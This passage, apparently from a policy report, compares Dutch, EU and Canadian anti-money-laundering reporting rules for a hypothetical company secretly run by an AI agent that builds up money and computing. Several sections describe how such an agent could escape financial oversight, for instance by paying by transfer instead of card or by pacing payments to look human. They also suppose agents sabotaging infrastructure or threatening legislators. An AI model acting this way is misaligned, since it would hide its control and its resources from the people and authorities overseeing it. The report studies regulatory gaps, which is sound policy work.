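The regulation keeps only a few threshold reports. Under Article 74, sellers must report the sale of a motor vehicle for 250,000 euros or more, or a boat or aircraft for 7.5 million or more, if the buyer wants it for non-commercial purposes. Banks that handle such a purchase must also report it.

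The other remaining report concerns cash. Article 80 forbids businesses to accept or make cash payments above 10,000 euros for goods or services, and the Dutch bill would lower this limit to 3,000 euros. The ban does not cover payments and deposits at the premises of a bank or payment firm, but those above the limit must be reported to the FIU. The Dutch government interprets this reporting duty as applying to businesses that trade in goods or provide services.

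Neither article applies to a company that earns and spends its money by bank transfer, whatever the amounts. By July 2030 the European Commission must report on whether to extend Article 74 to other goods. Lawmakers could in theory add servers and processors to the list, but the test company rents its computing, which is a service. It also buys for commercial purposes, which Article 74 leaves out.

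### Can a member state add its own indicators?

Under the recitals, an FIU may still publish indicators of the risks it sees in its own country, alongside AMLA's guidance. FIU-Nederland could, for example, describe companies whose owners have handed control to software. Such an indicator would help a bank decide whether it has a suspicion, but could not oblige the bank to report without one.

A general threshold with a binding fixed amount, such as the Dutch 15,000 euros for credit cards, would probably not survive a challenge. The regulation sets out its own threshold reports and exists largely to end national differences. The only express power it gives member states to add reporting duties covers lawyers, accountants and similar professions in high-risk types of transaction. A government could cite one recital in its defence, under which reported information "could also include threshold-based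 information". The Dutch government has not claimed the power to keep a general threshold.

Member states have more freedom over who must report, because the accompanying directive lets them apply the regulation to additional kinds of business if they can justify it. A country could try to designate cloud providers, which see an agent's computing bills and currently have no duty to report. The Dutch government does not currently plan to use this option. Even if it did, cloud providers would have to report only suspected crime, and heavy computing use alone would not require a report.

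### AMLA's templates and guidelines

Two documents that AMLA has to produce could bring AI-run accounts into the European system without new legislation. The first is a common format for reports. AMLA published a draft on 2 July 2026, held a hearing on 9 September and took comments until 20 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The regulation's deadline for sending the draft to the Commission was 10 July 2026, when the consultation was still open. The draft contains templates for different kinds of reporting entity. FIUs would have to use them, as would businesses that want to automate their reporting instead of using the FIU's own portal.

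Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the draft mentions no field in which a bank could mark that software operates the account. Such a field would let an FIU count and search for AI-run companies among the reports it receives, though it would not produce any additional reports. At present, the fact might appear only in an analyst's free text, or not at all.

AMLA must also issue guidelines on indicators of suspicious activity or behaviour by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so banks may have little time to study them. These guidelines are the natural successor to the Dutch indicators and the best place to describe an account whose owner cannot explain who or what gives the instructions. National FIUs have representatives on AMLA's general board, which must approve its rules, so FIU-Nederland could propose such an indicator itself. No published draft appears to name AI-run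 accounts. The regulation's provisions on AI, in Articles 75 and 76, cover banks' use of AI to analyse customers and require human oversight of the results, but do not address customers' use of AI.

Guidelines cannot widen Article 69. If AMLA listed "the company is run by an AI agent" as an indicator, banks would examine such companies more closely and report some they would otherwise have missed. They would still not report companies whose business proved honest.

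### The Dutch argument over the change

Dutch lawmakers chose the word "unusual" in the early 1990s because they wanted the duty to be as objective as possible, according to FEC's *OT/VT-narratief* (2024), an account of the system from a partnership of Dutch supervisory and investigative authorities. They thought that calling a transaction suspicious was a judgement for the police, and that a bank that made it would be branding its own customer a criminal. Projective Group's *EU-AML Framework alert* (2025) quotes a former finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, who argued in 2022 that the FIU is better suited to the in-depth investigation behind such a judgement. That argument still holds, because the regulation gives banks no access to police records.

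Supporters of the change expect it to reduce the burden on banks and their customers. Projective Group, a consultancy, adds that Dutch banks have had decades to learn the work, and reports that the finance minister has promised to press AMLA for clear and practical indicators. In its letter to parliament of 2 December 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgang antiwitwasaanpak*, 2026), the government says the two main aims of its policy are lower burdens for citizens and businesses and higher barriers for criminals. The Dutch banking association (NVB) welcomed the bill as a whole in its *Reactie van de Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken op de Implementatiewet* (2025).

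Abolishing threshold reports removes many documents but may save less work than hoped, because a computer can file them automatically. The reports that need judgement take more time, and those remain. Tax advisers will probably have to investigate more before each report, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *De Wwft van theorie naar praktijk* (2026), and the new term leaves them uncertain until somebody defines it further.

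The opposing worry is that FIU-Nederland will see fewer transactions. Losing the objective indicators will only modestly weaken crime detection, because their yield is low, but analysts will also lose background information on people they are already looking into. The power to question any bank without a prior report partly makes up for this. It does not help with companies that nobody has thought to ask about, which are likely to include law-abiding companies run by AI agents.

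The Dutch data protection authority accepts the need to fight money laundering but doubts that the expanding system achieves this, and it wants parliament to write a compulsory evaluation into the law, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens kritisch op nieuwe anti-witwaswet* (2026). It also warns that automated analysis could mark some groups as risky more often than others, subjecting innocent people to extra checks they cannot explain or contest. An indicator for AI-run companies would be open to the same objection, since most of the firms it flagged would be harmless.

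### The test company under Article 69

In the plain version, the bank again has nothing to report. The new rule catches less here than the Dutch rule it replaces because the credit card indicator is gone, but it leaves a better record at the bank.

In the unexplained-control version, the bank would probably report. The registered owner still counts as a beneficial owner, but the regulation requires a separate check on who controls the company by other means. He cannot answer that question, so he again looks like a front man. Under Article 69, the bank needs no other evidence for its suspicion. It must report to the FIU of the country where the bank is established.

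The bank must also hold any payment it suspects of being linked to criminal proceeds until it has reported. If the FIU gives no instructions within three working days, the bank may make the payment after weighing the risks. A British bank may have to wait seven working days. Under the accompanying directive, the FIU will be able to suspend a transaction for up to ten working days, or a whole account for up to five. It might not use that power here, because an owner with no answers is a weak sign of crime. FIU-Nederland's existing version of the power, which was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, is for cases with strong signs of laundering or terrorist financing, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *FIU-Nederland krijgt opschortingsbevoegdheid* (2026). Under that version the bank must also tell the customer about the suspension at once, so the agent would learn that an FIU was interested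 in it.

The owner could prevent the report by showing the bank that an AI agent runs the company under his authority and that he can switch it off. The check would then succeed because he is the human in control. As in the Dutch system, the bank would lose its ground for passing the information on once it learned about the agent.

In the cross-border version, no fixed reporting threshold applies to transfers of 30,000 to 50,000 euros, whether they go to a foreign supplier or into crypto-assets. The bank must consider the destination and use of the money, among other circumstances, so it should ask about an untouched crypto reserve, but the company can give the same lawful answer as before.

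Article 75 of the regulation newly allows banks, exchanges and other reporting entities to form partnerships to share information about customers, including customers they need to know more about before they can judge the risk. A bank and an exchange in such a partnership could learn more about a company than either could alone. They could see, for example, that it was earning money, renting computers and building a reserve with no human visibly involved. Their duty to report it would still depend on whether they suspected a crime.

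## Canada: business reports and disclosures on threats to national security

Two Canadian rules could bring a law-abiding company run by an AI agent to official attention. Banks must report every international electronic transfer of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), the country's FIU. If information FINTRAC holds may be relevant to national security, it must inform the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism, even if nobody suspects money laundering. Banks must report these transfers whether or not they are relevant to national security, so FINTRAC can hold a great deal of information about a company and still have no grounds to pass any of it on.

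### What businesses send to FINTRAC

A business must file a suspicion report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a completed or attempted transaction is related to a money laundering or terrorist financing offence. This duty applies to transactions of any size, according to FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report*. Since 19 August 2024 it has also covered suspected sanctions evasion, which means breaking Canada's restrictions on dealings with particular foreign states, companies or people. A bank does not have to report a payment just because it cannot explain it, though the lack of an explanation may contribute to a suspicion of crime.

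FINTRAC expects banks to draw that inference fairly readily. In September 2026 it penalised four credit unions and similar cooperatives, and the largest penalty, 676,500 Canadian dollars (C$), went to the only one that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Legal 500's *FINTRAC’s Recent Penalties* (2026) lists the warning signs in that case, including payments unusual in size or type for the customer, money that moved in and out of an account within a short period, and amounts without a justification. Another sign was a link to people the media or the police had connected with crime, so the case does not show that unusual payments are enough by themselves.

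Amendments passed in March 2026 also raise the maximum penalty for "very serious" violations, such as failing to report a suspicion, from C$500,000 to C$20 million, according to Mondaq's *FINTRAC Provides Information On Recent Changes To Canada’s AML Regime*. This gives Canadian banks more reason to report doubtful customers, while American regulators are encouraging banks to spend less time on them.

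Suspicion reports make up only about 1 per cent of the reports FINTRAC receives. The rest are threshold reports, which all start at C$10,000. For most threshold reports, a business must add up payments made within a 24-hour period if it knows that they are by or for the same customer, or for the same recipient. The counts in this table come from FINTRAC's annual report, and the totals are sums of the rows.

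| Report | Trigger | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International electronic transfer | C$10,000 or more into or out of Canada | 41,587,294 | 61,170,154 |
| Large cash transaction | A business receives C$10,000 or more in cash | 6,203,220 | 2,898,347 |
| Casino payout | A casino pays out C$10,000 or more | 292,350 | 263,568 |
| Large virtual currency transaction | A business receives crypto-assets worth C$10,000 or more | 86,405 | 137,105 |
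| Cross-border currency or seizure | Someone carries or sends C$10,000 or more across the border, or officers seize cash | 38,967 | 10,270 |
| Suspicious transaction | Reasonable grounds to suspect a listed offence | 631,137 | 633,882 |
| Total | | 48,839,373 | 65,113,326 |

International transfers accounted for 94 per cent of the reports in 2024–25. Insight Monitor (2024), a newsletter by a former FINTRAC employee, points out that the rule on international transfers does not cover a transfer between two Canadian accounts, which a bank reports only if it finds it suspicious. The virtual currency rule applies when a business receives crypto-assets, so an exchange does not have to file this report when it sells them to a customer for dollars.

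### No duty to report a security threat

A threat to national security alone does not trigger any of these reports. Suppose a banker believes that a foreign government secretly controls one of her customers, a profitable company with honest sales. She must report this to FINTRAC only if the facts also give her reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion.

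Some narrower duties come close to requiring reports on threats to national security. Businesses must report property that belongs to people or groups on official lists, such as listed terrorist groups. Under a ministerial directive, they must also make extra checks on transactions linked to Iran and report them. The crypto-asset platform Cryptomus handled more than 7,500 transactions from Iran in breach of this directive, according to Mondaq's *A Line In The Sand*, and the breach contributed to a record penalty of C$176,960,190. In these cases a business only has to recognise a name or a country, not judge whether a customer endangers Canada. Ministers can issue such directives only about dealings with foreign states and foreign entities, so they could not use one against a company whose payments all stay in Canada.

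### What FINTRAC must pass on under section 55.1

Section 55.1 of the Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (2026), in a version that took effect on 26 March 2026, sets out FINTRAC's duty to disclose information to CSIS. FINTRAC first analyses the reports and other information it has received. If the analysis gives it reasonable grounds to suspect that certain details, which the Act calls designated information, "would be relevant to threats to the security of Canada", it "shall disclose" them to CSIS. FINTRAC must do so even if the matter seems minor or its staff are busy.

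This trigger has the same wording in the Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (2021), which gives the section as it stood until June 2023. Later amendments added recipients but did not change the trigger.

"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a low standard. In training slides, FINTRAC places it just above a bare suspicion and below "reasonable grounds to believe", which is below the civil standard of proof. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *R v Chehil* (2013) that reasonable suspicion concerns possibilities, not probabilities, but must rest on objective facts that a court can examine. FINTRAC can therefore act on an uncertain sign of a threat, but not on a general fear about a type of technology.

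CSIS receives the information on the basis of this test alone. Other bodies may receive it too, each on a further condition:

- a police force, if the information is relevant to an offence arising from the threat;
- the border agency, if it is relevant to certain immigration cases or to smuggling and similar offences;
- the immigration department, if it is relevant to certain decisions on citizenship;
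- the Commissioner of Canada Elections, if it is relevant to a breach of election law;
- the defence department and the armed forces, if it is relevant to their own investigations of the threat;
- the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who supervises the large banks, if it is relevant to the superintendent's duties.

Parliament added the elections commissioner in March 2026. FINTRAC must record its reasons in writing whenever it decides to disclose. Section 55.1 does not require it to record reasons for deciding against disclosure, so there may be no explanation on record when an analyst considers a file and puts it aside.

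Designated information is a long list of details about a transaction and the people and companies involved, including names, addresses, account numbers, amounts, the payment's purpose and the source of the funds. It also covers the company's directors, anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it, and the relationships that FINTRAC suspects between the people involved. For an online transaction, FINTRAC may pass on the type of device and the time. These details could matter if a customer makes payments from a server at all hours.

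The list also includes the name of the "person or entity" that FINTRAC suspects of directing a transaction. An AI agent is neither, so FINTRAC could not name it under that heading. FINTRAC could still tell CSIS about the agent, because it may pass on a bank's grounds for filing a suspicion report and any information about the company's control and structure. Threshold reports contain no grounds for suspicion, so FINTRAC could hold hundreds of them on a company without learning that an AI agent made the payments.

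### What counts as a threat to the security of Canada

FINTRAC does not decide for itself what a security threat is. The Act borrows its definition from the law that governs CSIS, as a consolidated text from the Government of Canada (2005) already showed. Section 2 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985) has four limbs:

- espionage or sabotage against Canada or detrimental to its interests, and activities in support of either;
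- foreign-influenced activities that are detrimental to Canada's interests and are "clandestine or deceptive" or involve a threat to any person;
- activities directed toward or in support of serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological objective;
- activities directed toward undermining the constitutional system of government by covert unlawful acts, or intended ultimately to lead to its violent overthrow.

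Parliament amended section 2 in 2024 and removed several other definitions from it. The four parts of the definition still match those quoted in FINTRAC's early web page *Threats to the Security of Canada*, which described the centre's role towards CSIS.

The definition does not require the money to come from a crime. Lawfully earned profits can support sabotage, and a deceptive foreign operation can be detrimental to Canada without breaking a law. Like the British duty to report terrorist financing, the definition therefore suits the worry about AI better than a trigger based on the proceeds of crime, and it covers more than terrorism. Whether it covers an AI agent's accumulation of money depends on who, if anyone, the agent is working for and what it intends to do.

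#### An AI agent working for a foreign state

Suppose a foreign intelligence service sets up an AI agent, recruits a Canadian to be the registered owner of the agent's company, and uses the profits to rent servers for breaking into Canadian government networks. The first limb covers the company because it supports espionage. The limb on foreign-influenced activities also covers it, because the service hides its role and the operation harms Canada. Both limbs apply even if the company satisfies its customers and pays its taxes. Once FINTRAC has facts that point to such an arrangement, it must inform CSIS.

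The law treats this agent much as it would treat the human manager of a front company, but the facts are harder to find. Investigators often discover a front company by tracing the money that a foreign government sends it. A company that covers its own costs needs no such money after its first few months, so a payment trail may show only ordinary sales and computing bills. An agent also has no colleagues who might talk to investigators.

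The definition would not cover a company merely because a foreign state owned it. If the state were open about its ownership and the company only earned money, the activity would not be deceptive and would usually not be detrimental to Canada.

#### An AI agent with no human principal

An agent may have nobody directing it, because its owner has lost interest and its developer has lost track of it. If such an agent only collects money, no limb of the definition applies. If it attacked a power station, the result would be less certain. The definition covers "activities" without specifying who carries them out, so a Canadian lawyer could argue that it includes sabotage by an AI agent. In Britain, a bank has a duty to report money laundering only if it suspects "another person", a term that excludes software.

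The argument against is that several parts of the definition refer to human states of mind. Political violence must have a political, religious or ideological objective. An agent that cut a power line to protect its own servers would not have one in the usual sense, although an agent that threatened legislators to stop a law on AI probably would. The part on violent overthrow requires an intention. No Canadian court appears to have ruled on whether software can have such an objective or intention.

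The part on foreign-influenced activities fits poorly with an agent that nobody directs. The phrase most naturally means that a foreign government, organisation or person is shaping the activity. It could also be read to cover a model trained in California and running on servers in Ireland, but that reading would make most business software in Canada foreign-influenced.

Investigators would rarely know at the start that an agent has no principal. When software breaks into a government network, a foreign intelligence service is an obvious possibility, and the standard in section 55.1 is low enough for FINTRAC to act on that possibility. The law would become a problem only after CSIS had established that the agent had no principal.

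#### An AI agent gathering money for no known purpose

The test company is one of these cases. An official might argue that a record of its finances "would be relevant" if the agent later turned out to be dangerous, and that waiting for proof defeats the purpose of intelligence work.

That argument depends on too broad a reading of "relevant". The information has to be relevant to a threat, and each part of the definition describes activities, not capacities. Preparation counts, since the definition covers activities "directed toward" violence or in support of sabotage, but some fact must connect the preparation to that end. A large bank balance is not enough by itself, because any successful company's balance could also pay for sabotage.

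FINTRAC might have the grounds it needs if the company also paid a seller of stolen government passwords or sent money to a known front for a foreign intelligence service. Political spending alone would not be enough, because the definition excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent unless they accompany one of the listed activities. A company that openly and legally paid for a campaign against AI regulation would remain outside the definition.

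Parliament could add dangerous AI systems to the definition of "threats to the security of Canada", but that definition also limits what CSIS may investigate. Widening it would give CSIS more power to watch people as well as more reports from FINTRAC. Parliament could avoid expanding CSIS's powers by amending the financial reporting law to include a separate ground for disclosure. Canada did something similar with sanctions evasion. From the summer of 2023, FINTRAC could disclose information on sanctions evasion to Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. Businesses did not have to report their suspicions until a year later. FINTRAC made one such disclosure in 2023–24, according to Insight Monitor.

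### How CSIS and the police prompt a disclosure

Most disclosures begin when the police, CSIS or another agency sends FINTRAC a voluntary information record describing a person or company of interest. FINTRAC searches its database for the name, looks for connected people and accounts, and decides whether the legal test for disclosure is met. The agency that sent the record cannot search the database itself, and its request does not bind FINTRAC. But if CSIS explains in the record why it suspects somebody of espionage, it may give FINTRAC the facts needed to meet the test.

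Members of the public can submit these records too. A worried accountant could submit one, and in principle so could a cloud provider, if privacy and confidentiality rules allowed it. FINTRAC describes these records as concerning money laundering and terrorist financing, so it might not act on a letter about a lawful AI-run company.

A case in FINTRAC's slides shows how an outside lead can reveal the significance of routine reports. A foreign FIU told FINTRAC about 90 suspicious transfers, worth about 2.5 million US dollars over five years, by a company with links to the Russian defence sector. Several transfers, worth only about 75,500 dollars in total, had gone to a company in Canada. FINTRAC already held reports of that company's transfers to and from Hong Kong and China, along with suspicion reports from banks. The border agency had previously investigated the Canadian company over suspected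 illegal exports of military and dual-use goods. FINTRAC combined this information and sent disclosures to the border agency, the federal police and foreign FIUs. It classed the disclosures as related to money laundering, so FINTRAC can disclose even a case with an obvious security side on ordinary criminal grounds.

Once FINTRAC has a target, it can disclose lawful payments as well as suspicious ones. Insight Monitor gives the example of a terrorism suspect whose transactions may all go to CSIS or the police even if only one or two relate to terrorism. If CSIS had grounds to suspect the test company of working for a foreign state, every reported payment to a cloud provider could be relevant.

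An unknown company is much less likely to attract attention. In 2024–25, voluntary information records prompted 1,771 of FINTRAC's 2,730 disclosures, or 65 per cent. Queries from foreign FIUs prompted another 169, and 168 passed on information they had sent. FINTRAC started only 622 itself, about 23 per cent, and these averaged 130 transactions each, compared with 636 for those prompted by voluntary records.

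Even these 622 disclosures usually began with a known type of crime. FINTRAC works with banks on projects that each target one offence, and it publishes warning signs for that offence. The project on human trafficking produced 223 of the disclosures that FINTRAC initiated. That project and those on romance fraud, child exploitation, the wildlife trade and money laundering in British Columbia together produced roughly half of them. An analyst searching for the payment patterns of human traffickers will not find a software company with invoiced sales.

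### From 65 million reports to 2,730 disclosures

In 2023–24, FINTRAC received nearly 49 million reports and disclosed 966,705 transactions in 1,783 disclosures. Insight Monitor puts the proportion disclosed at about 2 per cent. In 2024–25, FINTRAC received about 65.1 million reports and disclosed 1,308,413 transactions, again about 2 per cent. These percentages are approximate because they compare transactions with reports, and one report can contain several transactions. The 2024–25 disclosures drew on 511,480 reports, equal to about 0.8 per cent of those received that year. This figure is also approximate, because some of those reports will have arrived in earlier years.

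Of the 2,730 disclosures, 411 (15 per cent) involved terrorist financing or threats to security. FINTRAC counts the two subjects together, so its figures do not show how many disclosures involved espionage or foreign interference but not terrorism. A disclosure can go to several agencies, and each receives its own package. CSIS received 335 of the 6,236 packages, about 5 per cent, while the federal police received 2,316.

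Disclosures about terrorism and security rose until 2016–17 and then declined, even though businesses were sending more reports than ever. Insight Monitor suggests several possible causes, including less terrorist activity and a move towards fewer, larger disclosures. Another is that banks and FINTRAC are poorly prepared for newer threats such as foreign interference. If so, they would probably do no better with AI agents, for which there appear to be no published warning signs.

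FINTRAC has since published its annual report for 2025–26. The Canadian Press' *Financial transactions watchdog steps up action against money service businesses* (2026) focused mainly on the report's account of enforcement, including 82 revoked registrations of money service businesses, up from 12 the year before.

Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, examined FINTRAC's work in a report of 29 October 2026. *Financial intelligence watchdog plagued by delays, auditor general finds* (Duggan, 2026) reports that FINTRAC took about four months on average to pass intelligence to law enforcement, and that investigators surveyed by her office indicated that half of it arrived too late to be useful. *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada’s money laundering watchdog* (Chouiekh, 2026) adds that FINTRAC relied on outdated technology and struggled to uncover new financial crimes.

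FINTRAC replied that FATF had just praised it for intelligence that police use in most of their money laundering investigations. CityNews' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026) confirms that the FATF assessment, published a month earlier, commended Canada's use of financial intelligence. Both judgements can be correct, because FINTRAC can be a good source for investigators who already have a name and still be poor at detecting people nobody is looking for.

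### Limits on what FINTRAC may disclose

Canadian law allows FINTRAC to collect so much information because it restricts what FINTRAC may disclose. FINTRAC may disclose only designated information, only to bodies named in law, and only when the relevant test is met. Anyone who improperly discloses or uses the information can be imprisoned for up to five years and fined up to C$500,000. FINTRAC also has no direct access to bank accounts and receives information from businesses only as the Act specifies.

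The Privacy Commissioner must review FINTRAC's protection of personal information every two years. The latest review found both progress and continuing problems and made nine recommendations, all of which FINTRAC accepted, according to Lexpert's *Privacy Commissioner evaluates data privacy practices at Canada's financial reporting agency*. Under these limits, a FINTRAC analyst who was alarmed by the test company could not informally alert a contact at CSIS.

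### The test company at a Canadian bank

If the test company were Canadian, its monthly revenue would grow from C$32,000 to C$640,000 within a year, at a rounded rate of 1.6 Canadian dollars to the euro. In the cross-border version, each payment abroad or into crypto-assets would be between C$48,000 and C$80,000. These payments would exceed the C$10,000 threshold at any plausible exchange rate.

In the plain version, FINTRAC receives no reports. All payments are bank transfers within Canada, so the bank does not report them for their size. The company's growth is unusual for the customer, which was one of the warning signs in the September penalty, but the invoices justify the amounts and nothing connects the company with crime. A request from CSIS would achieve little, because FINTRAC would have no transaction reports about the company. CSIS would have to rely on its own powers, such as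 applying to the Federal Court for a warrant.

This would change if a foreign customer, such as an American firm, paid a single invoice of C$10,000 or more by bank transfer, because the company would then appear in the database. Card payments to merchants generally fall outside the transfer rule, so paying a foreign cloud provider by card would avoid a report that a bank transfer would cause. Under the current Dutch rule, a card payment can cause a report that a bank transfer would avoid.

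In the unexplained-control version, the bank would probably file a suspicion report, as it would under the other four regimes. Official ownership records would be of limited help to the bank. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that FATF rated Canada only partially compliant on company ownership and recommended a national framework. Blakes' *2026 Federal Budget* (2026) reports that the federal budget of November 2026 proposes to give the government access to non-public ownership information. That access may help investigators more than banks.

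The report would join more than 630,000 other suspicion reports. In 2024–25, FINTRAC had the equivalent of 193 full-time staff for producing and sharing intelligence, according to its *Financial Transaction and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada's 2024–25 Departmental results report*, or one for every 3,300 suspicion reports, before counting threshold reports. If an analyst picked up the company's report, FINTRAC could send the file to the police on the ground that a hidden launderer might be in control. To send it to CSIS under section 55.1, FINTRAC would need a fact that pointed to a security threat, such as a payment to a known foreign front. The possibility that the unknown controller is a foreign spy would not be enough.

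Learning that an AI agent runs the company could end the matter or make it more serious. If the owner produced an ordinary contract with a software supplier and took back control, the suspicion of laundering would disappear, as it would in the Netherlands. If the contract led to a supplier with hidden links to a foreign intelligence service, FINTRAC would have stronger grounds than before to inform CSIS. If the agent had no principal and no known aim, FINTRAC would have no grounds to inform CSIS, even though many AI researchers would consider this the most worrying of the three cases.

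In the cross-border version, the bank automatically reports every payment abroad. If the company made five a month, FINTRAC would receive 60 reports a year, among about 61 million reports of international transfers. Those 60 reports would show the sender, the recipients and the steady rise in spending. None of the other four regimes would routinely give an FIU this record of a company that nobody suspects. But the AI agent would not appear in the reports, and they would not match the patterns of crime that FINTRAC searches for.

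Payments into crypto-assets produce a less complete record. If the company buys from an exchange abroad, its bank reports the outgoing transfer. If it buys from a Canadian exchange, the money stays in the country and the exchange receives dollars, so neither the bank nor the exchange has to file a threshold report. The company could then build up a large reserve in its own wallet, and FINTRAC would receive a report only if the company later sent C$10,000 or more of it to a Canadian exchange or another reporting entity.

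The records of foreign transfers would become useful if CSIS heard of the company from somebody else. Suppose an AI developer told CSIS that a copy of its model appeared to be running a Canadian business, and CSIS sent FINTRAC the company's name. FINTRAC could find the reported payments quickly, but its disclosure would take about four months if it matched the average the auditor general found. At 31 per cent growth a month, the company's revenue would nearly triple in that time.

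FINTRAC's answer would also depend on what CSIS knew. If CSIS had evidence that a foreign state had stolen the model and was using the company to pay for its operations, FINTRAC would have to disclose the payments. If CSIS knew only that the agent was earning money honestly and buying more computing power, no part of the definition would apply. FINTRAC would then have to keep the payment records to itself, and an employee who passed them on could go to prison.

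## The five regimes side by side: who would learn of the company, and who could act

In this table, "required" means a fixed rule mandates a report, "arguable" means the bank must judge whether it has grounds to report, and "absent" means no rule requires a report. Each cell also shows whether the FIU could pass the information on.

| Regime | Plain version | Unexplained-control version | Cross-border version |
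|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Absent: invoices explain the growth. FinCEN has nothing to pass on. | Arguable, and likely: the owner looks like a front for a criminal. FinCEN could inform police and security agencies. | Absent for invoiced payments. Arguable for a crypto reserve that nobody can explain, which FinCEN could then pass on. |
| United Kingdom | Absent: the bank suspects no crime. The UKFIU has nothing to pass on. | Arguable, and likely: same ground, with a very low standard of suspicion. The UKFIU could inform investigators. | Absent: size alone triggers no report. The UKFIU has nothing to pass on. |
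| Netherlands, until 9 July 2027 | Absent for bank transfers. Required for a credit card payment of 15,000 euros or more, but FIU-Nederland could not pass it on. | Arguable, and very likely: same ground. FIU-Nederland could pass it on while a hidden criminal remained possible. | Absent: neither bank transfers nor crypto purchases meet a fixed indicator. FIU-Nederland has nothing to pass on. |
| European Union, from 10 July 2027 | Absent: the bank suspects no crime. The FIU has nothing to pass on. | Arguable, and likely: the bank may base its suspicion on the failed check alone. The FIU could pass it on as suspected crime. | Absent: no fixed amount applies to transfers. The FIU has nothing to pass on. |
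| Canada | Absent for domestic payments. Required if a foreign customer transfers C$10,000 or more, but FINTRAC could not pass it on without signs of a crime or security threat. | Arguable, and likely: same ground. FINTRAC could inform the police, but CSIS only if some fact pointed to a security threat. | Required for each transfer abroad of C$10,000 or more. FINTRAC could not pass it on without signs of a crime or security threat. |

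All five regimes would probably produce a report on the unexplained-control version, but it would describe a hidden criminal instead of an AI agent. The result also depends on the owner being unusually frank. If he had said that he ran the company himself with the help of software, most banks would have accepted the answer, and the company would have looked like the plain version.

The two exceptions in the plain column depend on how the company pays or gets paid. An agent could avoid the Dutch report by paying from the company's bank account instead of by credit card, which is lawful and costs nothing. The same FIU could therefore receive a report about one company but not about another run by an identical agent.

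The usual recipients of an FIU's files could do little about the plain version even if they heard of it, because the company has committed no offence, owes no tax and poses no threat as CSIS defines it. Private parties could stop the company soonest. Its bank could close the account, subject to notice periods and national rules on closures, its cloud provider could end the contract, and its owner could dismiss the agent. The bank and the cloud provider both earn money from a customer who pays on time, and of the two only the bank must ask who is in charge.

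### Is any regime wider than the others?

The Dutch reporting duty is narrower than its label suggests, because outside the fixed indicators a report still requires a possible link with laundering or terrorist financing. Practice may be broader than the decree, since many of BFT's examples involve no offence and most of what banks report never becomes a suspicious transaction. Banks evidently report a lot on weak grounds. That is a good reason to expect a Dutch report on the unexplained-control version, but not on the plain version, because even weak grounds begin with something the customer has failed to explain. The main distinguishing feature of the Dutch system is that ministers can make any fixed kind of payment reportable by decree.

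The American provision on unexplained transactions is broader on paper than the Dutch subjective indicator. For the test company, the difference matters only if it holds a crypto reserve and gives no sensible reason for it. An American bank would normally have to report the reserve, and a Dutch bank might well report it too, because Dutch law treats a missing explanation as a sign of crime.

The American rule is arguably the narrower one in practice. The statute refers to possible violations of law, the Treasury is telling banks to spend less time on low-risk customers, and a bank need not record why it decided against filing a report. Banks that apply a broad rule cautiously may file fewer reports than banks under a narrower rule that a supervisor illustrates with dozens of examples.

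Canada comes closest to holding the evidence without being able to use it. In the cross-border version, FINTRAC would have a record of the company's foreign payments, but the definition of a security threat would stop it from telling CSIS about an agent that was only accumulating money. Even if Parliament widened that definition, the reports would go unnoticed among millions of others until somebody supplied the company's name. The definition is decisive only when FINTRAC already knows which company to look at and the agent has no foreign principal.

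### What a bank can see when an AI is in control

A more basic limit of all five regimes is that a bank needs some sign that an AI agent controls a company before it can report this or even wonder about it. A bank knows whose login was used, from which device and when, and how much money went where. An agent that uses the owner's login leaves much the same record as the owner would. Automatic payments are not a clue either, because companies have long used accounting software to pay invoices and wages.

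European payment law makes the problem harder to see. It requires strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves who they are in at least two ways, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that this has traditionally relied on a human to type the PIN or approve a notification on a phone, and that no current rule explicitly covers authentication started by anything else. One solution it describes is a digital token, limited in time and scope, that lets an agent show that its user has already authenticated. A bank could recognise payments made with such a token, but not an agent whose owner had given it his PIN and access to his phone.

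An account's behaviour can hint that an AI agent is operating it. KPMG, the accounting firm, suggests that banks watch for bursts of very small payments at all hours and for the rapid opening of multiple accounts. Freshfields says many fraud systems already raise an alert when payment requests follow each other quickly, because this often means somebody has taken over the account. These signs would reveal an agent that acts in rapid bursts, but the test company pays ordinary invoices at an ordinary pace, and an agent that wanted to look human could pay them during office hours.

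The card networks are building a more direct signal. In April 2025, Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay, a payment programme for AI agents whose "Agentic Tokens" stand in for the customer's card number. Visa (2025) followed in October with its *Trusted Agent Protocol*, which lets an agent identify itself to an online shop. According to its developer page, Visa offers the protocol to merchants and infrastructure providers so that they can tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots.

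Card-issuing banks have since begun testing payments started by agents, through a programme that Visa launched in Europe in March 2026 (Visa, 2026). Visa now reports live transactions with several of these banks, promises that issuers will keep full visibility, and is extending the model to payments between businesses. It has also announced an Agent Score and an Agentic Directory, part of an effort to let merchants and issuers check whether a payment comes from an approved participant, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Mastercard has published an open standard for verifying what a user authorised an agent to do and intends to develop it further.

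These identifiers would reveal little about the test company. They cover card payments through participating services, while the company receives its income and pays most of its bills by bank transfer. If the agent typed the company's card number into an ordinary checkout page, the bank would see an ordinary online purchase. Even a correctly marked payment would show the bank only that an agent had bought something, not whether the agent was helping a busy director shop or had replaced the director. The networks designed the identifiers to prevent fraud and help shops accept agents, and no reporting law obliges a bank to mention them to an FIU.

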